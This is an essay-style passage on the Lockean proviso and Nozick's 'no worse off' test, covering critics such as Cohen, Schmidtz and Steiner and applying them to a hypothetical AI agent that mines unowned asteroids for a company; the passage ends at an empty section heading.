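# The Lockean proviso and the taking of unowned resources by artificial agents

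## Locke's rule for taking from the common

The Lockean proviso is a condition on becoming the owner of something unowned. The English philosopher John Locke stated it in his *Second Treatise* of 1689, in a chapter on how private property could begin in a world God had given to everyone. He held that a person may take things out of nature and keep them where "enough, and as good" remains for others. Philosophers have argued over the condition mostly with farmland in mind. It could also matter for artificial agents, AI systems that choose and carry out actions towards goals over time, since some of them might reach parts of nature before any person can.

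Suppose a mining company runs an artificial agent that becomes good enough at designing and steering small craft to mine a metal-rich asteroid. Nobody owns the asteroid, and nobody else will be able to reach it, or the thousands like it, for another ten years. The agent doesn't rob or lie to anyone or damage anyone's equipment. It digs, builds more diggers and moves on to the next asteroid. How much may it take?

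A rule against theft doesn't apply to the asteroid, because it has no owner. The rule has to cover appropriation, the act by which someone comes to own a thing that nobody owned before. An unowned resource is a natural thing that no one has an exclusive right to, such as the asteroid or sunlight in space. Locke left only a hint about whether the company or the agent would become the owner, when he remarked that turf cut by his servant became the master's property. He said more about how much someone may take. They must leave enough for others and take no more than they can use before it spoils.

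### Joining labour to a thing

In Chapter V of the *Second Treatise*, Locke starts from the premise that God gave the earth to mankind in common, and sets out to explain how one man can come to own part of it without the agreement of all the other commoners. In section 26 he says that the fruits of the earth are there for people to use, and that a fruit cannot nourish a man until it is his and not another's. In section 27 he adds that every man owns his own person, and with it the labour of his body and the work of his hands. When a man takes something out of the state in which nature left it, he joins that labour to it, and nobody else can then take the thing without taking the labour too. So the thing is his, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others".

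Locke's best-known example is a man who picks up acorns under an oak, carries them home, boils them, eats them and digests them. Locke asks when the acorns became his, and argues that if picking them up did not make them his, nothing later could have. If the man had needed everybody's consent first, he would have starved with food all around him. Similarly, water in a fountain belongs to everyone until someone draws it into a pitcher, and a deer in the woods or a fish in the ocean becomes the property of whoever kills or catches it. To own land, a man must cultivate it, and he owns as much as he tills, plants and improves, provided he can use what it yields.

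Locke's rule does not apply to commons that the law keeps open, such as an English parish common. In section 35, he says that nobody may fence off part of one without the consent of the other commoners. A treaty that kept some part of nature open to all would presumably have the same effect.

In *Lockean Theories of Property*, Karl Widerquist (2010) finds at least five possible reasons in Locke's chapter on property why labour should create ownership, and notes that scholars have challenged all of them. The reasons are these: the labourer owns his labour; labour supplies most of the value of things (Locke's estimate rises from nine tenths to ninety-nine hundredths); the labourer deserves the result of his trouble; improving land leaves more for everyone; and people must be able to feed themselves without asking permission.

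The argument from starvation gives little support to a mining agent's claim, because the agent does not need food. It may not do much to support the acorn-gatherer's claim either. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher and one of the main modern readers of Locke on property, objects that a right to subsistence does not require exclusive ownership. Gopal Sreenivasan, another of those readers, answers that Locke never meant the starvation passage to justify ownership, but only to show that a demand for unanimous consent is absurd, which is a smaller and safer claim. Widerquist also reports a common objection to the argument from value, that it entitles the labourer only to the value he added. Locke could dismiss this because he thought raw nature was worth next to nothing. Anyone who thinks platinum is worth something before a machine digs it out will say that digging does not by itself entitle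 the miner to the metal.

### How much one act takes

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) questioned the step from joining one's labour to a thing to owning it. He imagines pouring a can of his own tomato juice into the sea, where its molecules spread evenly, and asks whether he now owns the sea or has wasted his juice. Mixing what I own with what I don't own might as easily make me lose the first as gain the second, and Locke's text gives no rule for telling the cases apart.

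Even if joining labour to an unowned thing makes it the labourer's property, it is unclear how much he comes to own. In another of Nozick's examples, a private astronaut clears a patch of ground on Mars. Has he mixed his labour with the patch, the whole planet, or the whole uninhabited universe? The labour alone does not settle this, because his shovel touched the planet as much as it touched the patch.

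Locke's examples differ on how far a claim based on labour extends. The gatherer gets the acorns he picked up, and the farmer gets the field he tilled, which suggests that the claim covers only the thing actually worked on. But in section 30, Locke writes that a man chasing a hare has already begun a property in her, because he has put labour into finding and pursuing her. The mining agent owns the ore in its holds under the acorn rule, while under the hare rule it has begun a property in every asteroid towards which it has a craft in flight, which could be a thousand asteroids by the end of the first year.

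Recent work in the Lockean tradition tries to tighten this up. Alabbar and Block (2026), in *Some General Remarks on Private Property*, treat "mixing labour" as shorthand for the first use of an object, and set five conditions that a thing has to meet before anyone can come to own it in that way:

- It is concrete. It exists in space and time, so that someone can physically do something to it. This rules out ideas and relations.
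- It is individuated, meaning that one can pick it out from whatever surrounds it.
- It is unowned at the time.
- Someone values it, which for these two writers requires that it be scarce and that it have a place in somebody's plan of production.
- It is controllable, in the sense that the owner can set terms for its use that bind other people.

The condition of individuation largely determines how much a person comes to own. A man who dips a bucket into a river has used the river, but he owns only the water in the bucket. A man who feeds some cattle from a wild herd owns those cattle and not necessarily the herd. Alabbar and Block also hold that crossing a piece of land does not make it yours, while seeding and tilling it does. They use the name "Columbian ownership" for the idea that someone could acquire a continent by landing on its shore and working a small piece of it.

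The astronaut therefore gets only his patch. That seems right, and it rules out the wilder claims an agent or its lawyers might make after a single landing. But it leaves two gaps, the first being that nobody has said how much use is enough. Alabbar and Block require that the taker has "sufficiently" used the object, and grant that different objects need different amounts of use. They also cite Waldron's complaint that no one can quantify the mixing of labour. It is unclear, then, whether a robot that scratches an asteroid and leaves a beacon is more like a man crossing a field or a man ploughing one.

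The other, more serious gap is that a rule of extent limits how much each act takes but not how many acts there are. This hardly matters for a human farmer, who has one body and a short ploughing season. But an agent that can build more diggers can perform ten thousand separate acts, each modest and well-bounded. The condition about value doesn't stop it either, because whether a thing has value depends on whether somebody has a plan for it, and an agent with large enough plans can find a use for almost any rock. Unlike Locke's clause, none of the five conditions refers to what is left for other people.

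### Enough, and as good

In section 33, Locke explains the clause with the example of a river. Nobody could think himself injured by another man's long drink if he had a whole river of the same water left to quench his thirst. Someone who leaves as much as another can use, Locke writes, "does as good as take nothing at all". He adds that land and water are the same in this respect, as long as there is enough of both.

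The example depends on the river being large and a man being able to drink only so much of it. In section 36, Locke generalises the second point: no man's labour could subdue or appropriate everything, and his enjoyment could consume only a small part, so he could not crowd out his neighbour this way. Locke thought this natural limit on property would suffice even in his own day, as full as the world seemed, and gave the example of a family settling in "vacant places of America". The premise fails for the mining agent, because its labour grows with every digger it builds and its consumption has no bodily limit. Scale matters even when the act has the same name, since "taking water" with a dam may change the river in a way that taking it with a cup does not.

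It can also be hard to tell whether what remains is as good. Helga Varden (2010), in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso's Appeal to Scientific Knowledge*, points out that what counts as a natural resource depends on what people know. Iron ore, for example, was not a resource before anyone knew about iron. She imagines a geologist who discovers huge oil deposits under the land of particular farmers. Shares that had been fair are now unfair, so holdings that everyone had thought rightful seem to need redistributing. The geologist can also choose where to look, and may avoid her friends' land. Other people's property then depends on her will, although Locke's rule was meant to subject each person to a law that binds everyone alike. It is also unclear whether the others may demand her findings, since on Locke's principles knowledge is the fruit of her labour.

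Varden writes about human scientists, but the difficulty gets worse when the first taker is also the best prospector. Suppose that only an artificial agent can tell from spectra which asteroids hold platinum. It takes five hundred asteroids and leaves five thousand. That leaves plenty for others by number, but only the agent can know whether the remaining asteroids are "as good" as the ones it took.

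All this assumes that leaving enough is a requirement, and not every reader of Locke accepts that. The trouble comes from the words "at least". Compare two claims:

1. If a taker leaves enough and as good for others, then he owns what he has taken.
2. A taker owns what he has taken only if he leaves enough and as good for others.

On the first claim, leaving enough is a sufficient condition of ownership, because taking then plainly harms nobody. This condition does not settle cases of scarcity. On the second claim, leaving enough is a necessary condition, and a taker who fails to do so gets no title. Waldron holds that Locke never asserted the second claim. Locke wrote that appropriation is valid "at least where" there is enough left, not that it is valid where there is at least enough left. His wording identifies an easy case and allows that there may be others. According to Widerquist,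 some readers go further and treat the clause as a mere description of the first ages, when people who took only what they could use left plenty behind without trying.

Matthew Kramer gives the standard reply to the claim that leaving enough and as good for others is sufficient. In his example, I shoot a rhinoceros and leave enough for everybody else who wants to shoot one. You think that rhinos are sacred and should all stay in the wild. You may still have a complaint against me, even though I left enough and as good for you to take. So leaving enough cannot be sufficient, unless one adds the assumption that nobody values having the whole stock left alone. Somebody who wants the Moon to stay as it is could make the same objection to a fair division of its surface. This is a good argument about property but a weaker one about Locke, because he may have mistakenly treated the clause as sufficient.

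The wording of the sections that follow is better evidence. Widerquist notes how often Locke uses words such as "injury", "prejudice" and "complaint" between sections 27 and 36. Locke repeatedly says that the other commoners cannot object, because they have as much as before. If that is what makes the taking innocent, then a taking that leaves them with less is unjustified, though strictly this does not prove it wrong. But the taker now has to justify it, and even Waldron, by Widerquist's account, admits that there is a problem when people do not have enough left. Sreenivasan and James Tully take a middle position, reading the words "at least" to allow other routes to a valid title, such as compensating the people who lose out or getting their consent.

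Some defenders of property would rather drop the clause. Israel Kirzner, Jan Narveson and Murray Rothbard all argue, in different versions, that people have no positive right to natural resources, so nobody's rights are violated even if others take everything. Their opponents answer that a taking interferes with anyone who could otherwise have used the thing. Widerquist sides with the opponents and thinks any justification of property is unpersuasive without the clause. The clause made little difference in most of the cases these writers had in mind, since no single taker was ever going to get everything. It matters much more for the mining agent, which without the clause would be allowed to mine every asteroid it can reach in its ten years, leaving latecomers no grounds for complaint. Nozick, in the same book as the astronaut example, keeps a mild version of the clause, which requires that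 others not end up worse off for losing the freedom to use the thing.

Scholars also disagree about how many limits Locke set, identifying as many as three: a rule against waste, a duty of charity that entitles everyone to subsistence, and the clause about leaving enough for others. Charity appears in Locke's *First Treatise*, and readers disagree on whether the *Second* relies on it. Widerquist thinks all three can be combined into a single proviso because each stems from the belief that people should be free to use resources to meet their needs, although he concedes that this reading is more secular than Locke probably intended. But combining them makes the rule against waste only a means of ensuring that enough remains, while Locke treated it as binding in its own right.

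### Plums, nuts and metal

Locke introduces the rule against waste, or spoilage limit, in section 31 to answer the objection that if gathering acorns makes them yours, you may gather as many as you like. A man may take only as much as he can use "before it spoils", and anything beyond this belongs to others. If fruit rots or venison goes bad in his keeping, he has invaded his neighbour's share and is liable to punishment. The limit holds even where there is plenty for everyone. Many secular readers find this puzzling, because the waste then leaves no one short, but Locke's reason is that God made nothing for man to spoil or destroy.

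The rule against spoilage limits accumulation less than it seems to, though, as Locke himself shows in section 46. A man who has more plums than he can eat in the week before they rot wrongs nobody by swapping them for nuts that will keep for a year. Nor does he wrong anyone if he trades the nuts for a piece of metal because he likes the colour, or his sheep for shells, or his wool for a diamond, and keeps these all his life. He may heap up as many durable things as he pleases, because he oversteps the bounds of just property by letting something perish uselessly in his hands, not by the "largeness of his Possession".

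Locke extends the same reasoning to land through his account of money. He imagines an island with a hundred families, enough land for a hundred thousand times as many, and nothing fit to serve as money. Nobody there would have a reason to farm more than his family could use or barter away, because the surplus would rot. If the islanders had something lasting and scarce that everyone would accept in exchange, a farmer would immediately begin to enlarge his holdings. He could sell the extra crop for gold, which does not decay, and so could fairly hold more land than he needed to produce what he used. Locke concludes that by agreeing to put a value on gold, people have tacitly agreed to unequal possession of the earth. In section 36, he says that without money, the old rule that each person may have as much as he can use would still hold without leaving anyone short, because the world has enough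 land for twice its inhabitants.

The farmer's plums rot, and he can eat only so many. Trade solves the first problem, but only if he finds a neighbour who wants plums. The mining agent has neither problem. Metal keeps, and so does ice on a cold enough rock. Energy is harder to hoard because sunlight that hits a panel has to go somewhere at once, but the agent can use it to refine ore, split water into fuel or run computations and store the results. Like the exchange of plums for nuts, this turns something perishable into something durable, but it needs no second party. It does not even need Locke's argument from the use of money, which at least rested on something other people had consented to, because durable goods were free to hoard before money came in. The spoilage limit could still forbid little more than careless waste, such as a collector that gathers power and dumps it as heat because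 nothing is using it.

One of Locke's best-known defences of private land depends on people wanting only a limited amount. In section 37, he reckons that an enclosed and cultivated acre yields ten times as much as an acre lying wild, though he suspects the true figure is nearer a hundred. A man who lives off ten farmed acres would have needed a hundred wild ones, so by fencing in ten he "may truly be said, to give ninety acres to Mankind". But he leaves the ninety acres to others only if he wants a fixed amount. If he has a use for everything he can produce, he will fence those too, and because farming makes each acre ten times as productive, he has ten times the reason to want it. Likewise, the more productively an agent whose goals have no natural stopping point can use an asteroid, the more reason it has to claim it.

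The rule against waste is meant to limit taking, but it can also be used to justify it. Locke called land without tillage or pasture "waste", and in section 45 he wrote that great tracts of it still lay in common where the inhabitants, who included the native peoples of America, had not joined in the use of money. Widerquist cites several authors who read the rule as support for enclosure in Britain and colonies abroad, on the grounds that peasants and hunters did not use the land to its fullest and so a more industrious proprietor could take it. If that reading is right, he remarks, this part of the theory is rather unappealing. The rule might then also fail to restrain a very capable machine. If a system got a thousand times as much out of a square kilometre as any human user could, the same argument could be used to justify its taking land from people, at least where they used the land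 but did not yet own it.

The requirement to leave enough for others must therefore provide nearly all of the limit on taking. It would most naturally work as what Nozick called a side constraint, a rule that forbids certain acts whatever good they would do and permits all others. An agent that obeys such a rule perfectly still has its goals, and more energy, material and computing power would help with almost any large goal, so the agent has a reason to take everything the rule permits.

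## Nozick's test: is anyone worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned?

Nozick settles for a weaker version of Locke's proviso, which requires only that nobody end up worse off, because the stronger, more obvious version seems to forbid property altogether.

### The argument that runs backwards

Nozick sets out an argument that if Locke's condition fails today, it never held, at least for property that owners can keep for good and leave to their heirs. This contradicts the common view that the condition held when land was plentiful and has since stopped holding. Suppose Z is the first person who finds nothing left worth taking. Y, the last taker, left Z without the freedom to use what Y took, so Y's taking broke the condition. But if Y was not allowed to take anything, then X, who came just before him, left Y with nothing he could rightfully take, so X broke the condition as well. The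 same reasoning applies to W, who came before X, and so on back to A, who took first, when nearly everything was still unowned.

The size of the original stock makes no difference. Suppose there are n asteroids and more than n parties who will eventually want one. Taking the nth asteroid leaves somebody with none, so the rule forbids it. Taking number n − 1 would then leave the next party with nothing they may take, so the rule forbids that too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier taking, back to the first.

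David Schmidtz's *The Institution of Property* (1994, later revised) quotes half a dozen philosophers who reached much the same conclusion by a shorter argument. Judith Thomson argues that the world contains only finitely many things, so every taking leaves less for others, and nobody could come to own anything if they literally had to leave as much. The economist Anthony de Jasay, writing for the website Econlib, accepts the backward argument and adds that new discoveries don't rescue the condition. A prospector who finds gold makes it slightly less likely that the next one will find an equally good mine, so the cost of finding things goes up on average.

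Under this rule, an artificial agent could not take even one rock, and a hungry man could not pick an acorn once acorns were scarce. That is a strange result for a rule meant to explain how people can feed themselves without wronging anyone.

### Losing the use of a thing

Nozick thinks the argument moves too quickly, because it treats as one two losses that Z might suffer when Y fences off the last plot. Z loses the chance to make a plot his own, and he may also lose the use of land he could previously graze or gather from without owning it. A strict condition protects him against both losses, while a weaker one protects only his use. Under the weaker condition, Y may have done nothing wrong, since Z may still have open land to use even though none is left for him to own. If Y did nothing wrong, the argument gives no reason to fault X. Nozick adds that people crowded onto the remaining open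 land would be worse off too, so takings might have to stop well before the last plot is taken.

Nozick adopts a version of the weaker condition. Under his test, a taking gives no permanent title if it worsens the position of people who are no longer free to use the thing. Other harms don't count, such as leaving less for others to appropriate, or using the material to make a rival product that takes someone's customers. A taker who would otherwise fail the test may still go ahead if he compensates the others so that they are no worse off.

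That last clause matters more than the distinction between owning and using. In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, G. A. Cohen (1986) points out that a condition that protected free use and allowed no compensation would forbid fencing off the last of the common land, at least if this left some people with none. Yet the capitalist societies that Nozick defends have done just that. Even the strict condition does not start the backward argument if the last taker can compensate those who come too late, so an agent able to compensate them may take everything.

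Cohen illustrates the test with someone who encloses a stretch of common beach, charges a dollar a day for entry and picks up the litter every night. The taking passes if everyone who wants to use the beach would rather pay a dollar for the clean beach than use the old one for free. The test compares people's position with a baseline, which here is the beach as it would have been had it stayed open.

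Nozick wavers about this baseline. He first says that fixing it needs more investigation than he can give it, and suggests estimating how much of all income comes from raw materials and unimproved land, to see how much the answer matters. A few pages later he says that the baseline is so low, compared with what a society with private property produces, that the question of a violation arises only in a catastrophe or on a desert island. His confidence comes from familiar economic claims, such as that private owners use resources efficiently, try out new ideas without having to persuade a committee, and hold back resources to sell later. As Cohen observes, this makes Nozick's defence of property rights depend on facts about consequences, which he had seemed to avoid by emphasising rights.

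### Water holes and medicines

In Nozick's best-known case, nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. Nor may anyone get round this by taking one of several holes and buying the rest. If a man owns one hole among many and the others dry up through no action of his, he still may not charge what he likes, though Nozick says the case would be different if his hole had survived because of special precautions he took. Someone who owns the only island in an area also may not order a castaway off it as a trespasser.

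Nozick says that each title to property carries a "historical shadow" of the proviso. Even if the original taking was proper, later purchases, uses or accidents can combine with it to leave people below the baseline, and the owner's rights then shrink. On Nozick's theory, the owner never had a right to use his property in a way that leaves people below the baseline, so an emergency has no such right to override.

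Rules about how much a single act can take don't limit the number of acts. The shadow helps with this gap, because ten thousand modest takings that together leave people worse off fail Nozick's test just as one enormous taking would. He also applies the limit to what owners do "in coordination with others or independently of them", so an agent could not escape it by dividing its claims among copies of itself. But one of his reasons for thinking that the limit will almost never matter doesn't carry over to unowned things. He argues that someone who buys up a scarce substance drives up the price of the rest, which makes it harder to get it all. Asteroids have no sellers to raise the price, so the five-hundredth is no harder for the mining agent to take than the first, and probably easier, since by then it has more diggers.

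Inventors pass the test much more easily than owners of water holes do. Suppose a medical researcher makes a drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Patients may die without it, but the researcher passes the test because they can get the same chemicals and would have had no drug without him. Nozick compares him with the only surgeon able to perform a certain operation, who does not wrong her patients by eating ordinary food to stay alive. An artificial agent that designs a better medicine or solar cell from plentiful materials also passes, even if people come to need the product badly.

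The agent on the asteroid falls somewhere between the researcher and the owner of the water hole. Nozick discusses a similar case, in which someone finds a healing substance in an out-of-the-way place and takes the whole supply. At first he makes nobody worse off, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that others would have, so Nozick suggests that the finder's right might have limits, perhaps on what he can leave to his heirs. Nozick would put a time limit on patents for the same reason. On this reasoning, the mining company's claim passes the test for ten years, because nobody else could have reached the asteroid in that time. From the eleventh year, the company has to show that others are no worse off because the asteroid is gone. If the metal has already been made into more diggers, the company may have to pay.

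### A hundred people and one agent

In a simple example, a hundred people use an unowned resource, and open use gives each of them 2 units, or 200 in all. An artificial agent then takes the whole resource and produces 1,000 units from it. It gives each person 3 units, or 300 in all, and keeps 700 for itself or for its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The taking passes Nozick's test because each person now gets 3 units, more than the 2 they would have got from open use.

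The agent gave people more than it had to. Nozick's test requires only that nobody be worse off than if the resource had stayed unowned, so the agent could have given each person exactly 2 units and kept 800.

### Why compare with open use?

Cohen objects to the baseline. He imagines two people, A and B, living off the same open land without getting in each other's way. A gets m bushels of wheat from it and B gets n. A then takes all the land, or at least so much that B cannot live off the rest, and offers B a wage of n + p bushels to work for him. B has to accept. A ends up with m + q, where q is greater than p. The taking passes Nozick's test even though A gains more than B, who gains nothing if p is zero.

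Cohen then asks how the two would have fared if B had taken the land. The numbers below illustrate his cases, with m and n set at 10, p at 1 and q at 9.

| What happens to the land | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| It stays open | 10 | 10 |
| A takes it | 19 | 11 |
| B takes it and organises the work as well as A | 11 | 19 |
| B takes it and organises the work better than A | 20 | 25 |

If B is as good an organiser as A, their positions would have been reversed had B taken the land first, so A is ahead only because he moved first. Perhaps B held back out of consideration for A. If B is the better organiser, both would have had more wheat with B in charge, yet A still passes the test and may keep B out. A need not raise the output himself, either. He can take the land and pay B the same 11 bushels to design the division of labour. Likewise, a company could claim the resource in the hundred-person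 example, pay one of the hundred 3 units to invent the process that yields 1,000, and pass the test without contributing anything except the claim.

Cohen also questions the assumption that the land starts out belonging to nobody. If A and B owned it jointly, A could not fence off part of it without B's consent, and B could refuse until A made a better offer. Similarly, one co-owner of a house cannot take a third of it for himself, even if the rest is worth more than the other owner's share of the whole house. If the hundred people owned the land jointly, they could hire the agent to do the same work and produce the same 1,000 units for a fee of 400. They would then divide the other 600 among themselves and get 6 each instead of 3.

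A fee of 400 is only one possible bargain. The people would not accept less than the 2 units they already have, and an agent with no costs and no better use for its time might work for almost nothing, so a deal could leave each person with anything from 2 to 10 units. Under Nozick's test, the taker may keep everything above 2.

Nozick partly answers this by remarking that believers in collective property also need a theory of how it arises. They have to explain why the people who live in an area have rights over its minerals that people elsewhere lack. This objection is stronger against a nation's claim to its own oil than against a claim made on behalf of everybody. Cohen himself raises a more serious problem. If people need the community's permission to use any part of the external world, they can do practically nothing on their own, and owning themselves is not worth much. If the permission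 has to be unanimous, one person could block a deal that would triple the income of the other ninety-nine. A majority vote would solve this, but it would also let fifty-one people dispose of what the other forty-nine live on.

So far the comparison has covered only wheat. Cohen finds it extraordinary that libertarians, of all people, neglect the fact that B used to run his own working life and now takes orders from A. If this is a loss, nobody can tell whether A's taking passes the test without putting a value on it. The hundred people may not have to take orders, but they go from getting 2 units by their own efforts to receiving 3 from a machine. If this change bothers anyone more than the extra unit benefits them, they are worse off, and the taking fails Nozick's own test. Measuring such a loss would be very difficult. De Jasay, in his Econlib essay, asks whether free beef cattle made up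 for the buffalo hunts that Native Americans on reservations had lost, and thinks almost any answer is as contestable as any other.

A taking can also benefit a person against his will. Nozick would call it unjust to tax a man for a health scheme that leaves him better off, but he allows A to fence off the land over B's protests as long as B is no worse off. Nozick could reply that the tax violates the man's rights, while the fence does not violate B's. Cohen answers that this reply relies on the theory of property that is in dispute.

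Choosing a baseline to replace open use is harder. Once other comparisons count, someone can always point to an arrangement that would have suited them better. Even in the deal that gives everyone 6 units, each of the hundred could complain that she might have taken the resource first, hired the agent for 400, paid the other ninety-nine people 2 units each and kept 402. Cohen accepts this. He concludes that almost certainly every economic system, capitalist or not, would fail a defensibly strong proviso, and that we must give up testing systems in this way. His objection seriously weakens Nozick's baseline but doesn't supply another. People who want a stricter limit need a separate argument for it, for instance from a right to an equal share or to enough to live on independently.

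### Ruined reefs and lucky latecomers

Schmidtz questions whether a thing left open will still be there later, which both the backward argument and the comparison with open use tend to assume. He thinks the right reply to the complaint that a taking does not leave enough and as good is "compared to what?" The commons may once have been in good condition and now be close to ruin.

Schmidtz describes coral reefs in the Philippines and Tonga where people used to fish with lures and traps. More recently, some have poured bleach into the water, which suffocates the fish so that they float to the surface, but also kills the coral. A fisherman who refuses to do this does not save the reef for his children, because someone else will use bleach there. To save it, someone has to be able to keep others out. Schmidtz's more hopeful example is the Cayman Turtle Farm, founded in 1968, when by some estimates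 only three to five thousand Atlantic green turtles were left in the wild. As few as one in a thousand wild hatchlings survives to adulthood, but well over half of the farm's captive-bred turtles did, and at its peak the farm was rearing more than a hundred thousand. Schmidtz concludes that when a resource is scarce and open to all, the proviso may require people to appropriate it.

He also denies that the first arrivals are the lucky ones. He says the English settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607 got their land without buying it from an earlier owner, but were far poorer than people who have to pay for land today, and that even the poorest people now outlive them by decades. Each taking reduces the stock of things left to appropriate but typically adds far more to the stock of things people can buy.

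This is a good reply where open use is destroying a resource, but it also lowers the baseline. If overuse were about to cut what each of the hundred people gets from 2 units to 1, the agent could give them 1 unit each and still pass the test.

The reply works less well for the mining agent. An asteroid does not wear out when everyone leaves it alone. As long as nobody else can reach it, it is very nearly the "time capsule" that Schmidtz says a commons is not, and the risk of a ruinous scramble arises only once several miners can get there. Makovi (2015), in *The "Self-Defeating Morality" of the Lockean Proviso*, adds that appropriation can increase supply only over time. In the very short run supply is fixed, so nobody else can have what one person takes. Schmidtz also says that his essay does not settle whether the property should be private or public. A village that keeps outsiders off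 its reef can save the coral as well as a single owner could. The reef example therefore supports letting somebody exclude others, but it does not show why the first to arrive should keep 700 units out of 1,000.

It is also unclear how well the gains of past latecomers predict what would happen if artificial agents took unowned resources. Schmidtz distinguishes between justifying a rule of first possession and justifying each taking under it, and compares the takings to moves in a game. A move may look arbitrary on its own and still be fair if the game is worth playing. Nozick sometimes defends takings in a similar way, by comparing a whole system of private property with a system of common use, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* point out that this fits poorly with a theory that judges individual acts. Past latecomers grew rich in a system with a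 great many participants, who needed one another as workers and customers. The result might be quite different if one agent could take most of the resources and had little use for anyone else's labour.

Schmidtz advises people who would rather keep things as they are to stake a claim of their own, as hunter-gatherers might do with their territory. People who are ten years from being able to reach an asteroid cannot follow this advice.

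### Rejecting the proviso

Libertarians who would drop the proviso altogether don't need a baseline. Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, calls their position radical right-libertarianism and notes that some of them defend it on the ground that the things start out unowned. Kinsella, in *Down With the Lockean Proviso*, uses this point against objectors, arguing that anyone who objects to another person's owning a plot of land is claiming a property right in it, and that the person who was there first has the better claim. Kinsella lists the economist Murray Rothbard and de Jasay as fellow critics of the proviso.

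The challenge does not address the usual reply, that taking something interferes with people who could otherwise have used it. A shepherd, for example, can object to losing his grazing without claiming to have owned the pasture.

De Jasay's version, in his Econlib essay, avoids this mistake by treating lost use separately from lost opportunity. He leaves open whether a taker owes former users compensation or whether they have no claim because they did nothing to secure their access. He is much firmer about lost opportunities, asking why seizing one should put a person in debt to people who had the same chance and let it go. That is a fair question about two prospectors with the same map and equipment, but the hundred people had no means of producing 1,000 units, so they didn't pass up a chance to do it.

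The economist Israel Kirzner bases ownership on discovery. His "finders-keepers" rule, which Liberty Fund's *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice* summarises, gives an unowned object to the first person who discovers that it is available and takes it. Kirzner argues that the discoverer of a resource creates it, and so deprives nobody of something they already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the argument in a brief note without giving reasons. Even if the argument works, it covers only part of what an agent might take. It could apply to platinum that only the agent's instruments can detect, but not to sunlight or the Moon, which were never hidden from anyone.

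Makovi objects on economic grounds, drawing on Harold Demsetz's theory that property emerges when things become scarce. He argues that the proviso is superfluous when a thing is plentiful, and that when it is scarce, nobody can take some and leave as much for others. The proviso therefore blocks ownership exactly where people need it. This is a strong objection to the strict condition, but Nozick's test largely avoids it, because a taker can compensate others instead of leaving as much behind. Makovi rejects Nozick's version too, partly because he thinks nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. But Nozick's test compares each person's position with what that same person would otherwise have had, though this is still hard to do.

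Without a proviso, the agent owes the hundred people nothing. It can keep all 1,000 units while each of them loses the 2 they used to get. If the resource is the only drinking water within reach, they may die, and on this view nobody has wronged them. Nozick defended private property, but he included the proviso to deal with cases like this one.

### How much the agent has to pay

Nozick's test therefore restrains the agent more than having no proviso would. Let N be the number of people, u what each would get from open use, and Y what the agent produces. The agent passes if it gives each person at least u, so it can keep up to Y − Nu. In the example this is 1,000 − 200, or 800, and everyone else is guaranteed 20% of the product. Because Nu doesn't depend on Y, the guaranteed share shrinks as the agent gets more productive. An agent that got 10,000 units from the same resource would still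 owe only 200, or 2%, and one that got a million would owe 0.02%.

The size of the fee depends on what people could have done with the resource themselves. The fee could be substantial if they already live off the resource, as with farmland or a river, and because of the historical shadow the agent cannot pay it once and then let people fall below the baseline. The fee is zero for as long as people would have got nothing from the resource, as with an asteroid that only one company can reach. The test therefore gives people some protection for what they already use but hardly limits an agent that takes things only it can reach.

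The fee might rise later if other people would have caught up. Suppose that in ten years the hundred people would have had their own agents, and open use would then have given each of them 8 units. A payment of 3 would no longer be enough. Nozick's remarks about patents support counting this later gain, because he wants an inventor's monopoly to last only about as long as it would have taken someone else to invent the same thing. But he also suggests that someone who claims to have made the invention independently may have to prove it. If latecomers carried the same burden here, the hundred people would have to prove what they could have done with a resource they had not been free to use for ten years.

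## Stricter tests: equal shares, rent, sufficiency and independence

A taker can pass Nozick's test by leaving others no worse off, however much it gains. Philosophers who think this is too little have proposed stricter conditions, which would require that people get a share of the resource, a share of its value, enough to live on, or some protection from the taker's power. The example of the hundred people shows how far these conditions differ. Open use gave each person 2 units. The agent then took the whole resource, made 1,000 units from it and paid each person 3.

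### An equal part of the resource

Hillel Steiner founded the modern form of left-libertarianism, the view that people own themselves but have equal claims on natural resources. His rule, quoted in *Enough and as Good* (Kogelmann and Ogden 2018), is that each person may mix his labour with no more than an equal share of raw natural resources, and that anyone who works on more gives up his title to the extra labour. With n claimants, the limit is 1/n of the resource.

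Steiner reasons that there must be some just way to own things that start out unowned, and that nobody begins with a better right to them than anyone else. So each person is entitled to an equal bundle and has a duty not to take more. Equal shares also answer Nozick's backward argument, at least while the number of claimants stays the same. If there are a hundred claimants, a hundredth of the resource is left for the last, so nobody before him did anything wrong.

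If the company behind the agent counts as one claimant alongside the hundred people, it may take 1/101 of the resource. If output rises in proportion to the part used, the agent makes about 9.9 units from its share, and the hundred people make 1.98 each from theirs. Taking everything and paying each person 3 units breaks the equal-shares rule, but it leaves them with more than they would have if they kept their shares and carried on as before. They would do better to rent their shares to the agent, if they can charge enough.

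The rule causes problems when new people arrive. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean ‘Enough-and-as-Good’ Proviso*, imagines 30 units of land that A and B have split equally. B works hard to make a fantastic wine, and over the years A trades 8 units of his land for it and drinks it. Then C arrives with a right to 10 units. A has 7 left and needs 5 to live on, so he can give up only 2. The other 8 would have to come from B, who earned them through her own work. Varden finds this highly unfair to B, but it would also be hard to tell C that he has come too late. She also asks how anyone could show that two different lakes are equally good. If they are, the person offered the second lake can ask the taker why he doesn't have that one instead.

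Left-libertarians can answer both points by equalising value instead of acreage. Spafford (2023), in *When ‘Enough and as Good’ is Not Good Enough*, notes that Steiner measures shares by market value, which can be transferred without transferring land. Suppose each unit of land in Varden's example commands a rent of 1 a year, which the holder pays into a fund that A, B and C share equally. B pays 23 and gets 10 back, A pays 7 and gets 10, and C pays nothing and gets 10, without taking land from anyone. B still has to pay for land she has already bought, but if the charge had existed from the start, she would have given less wine for that land.

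### Rent on what nobody made

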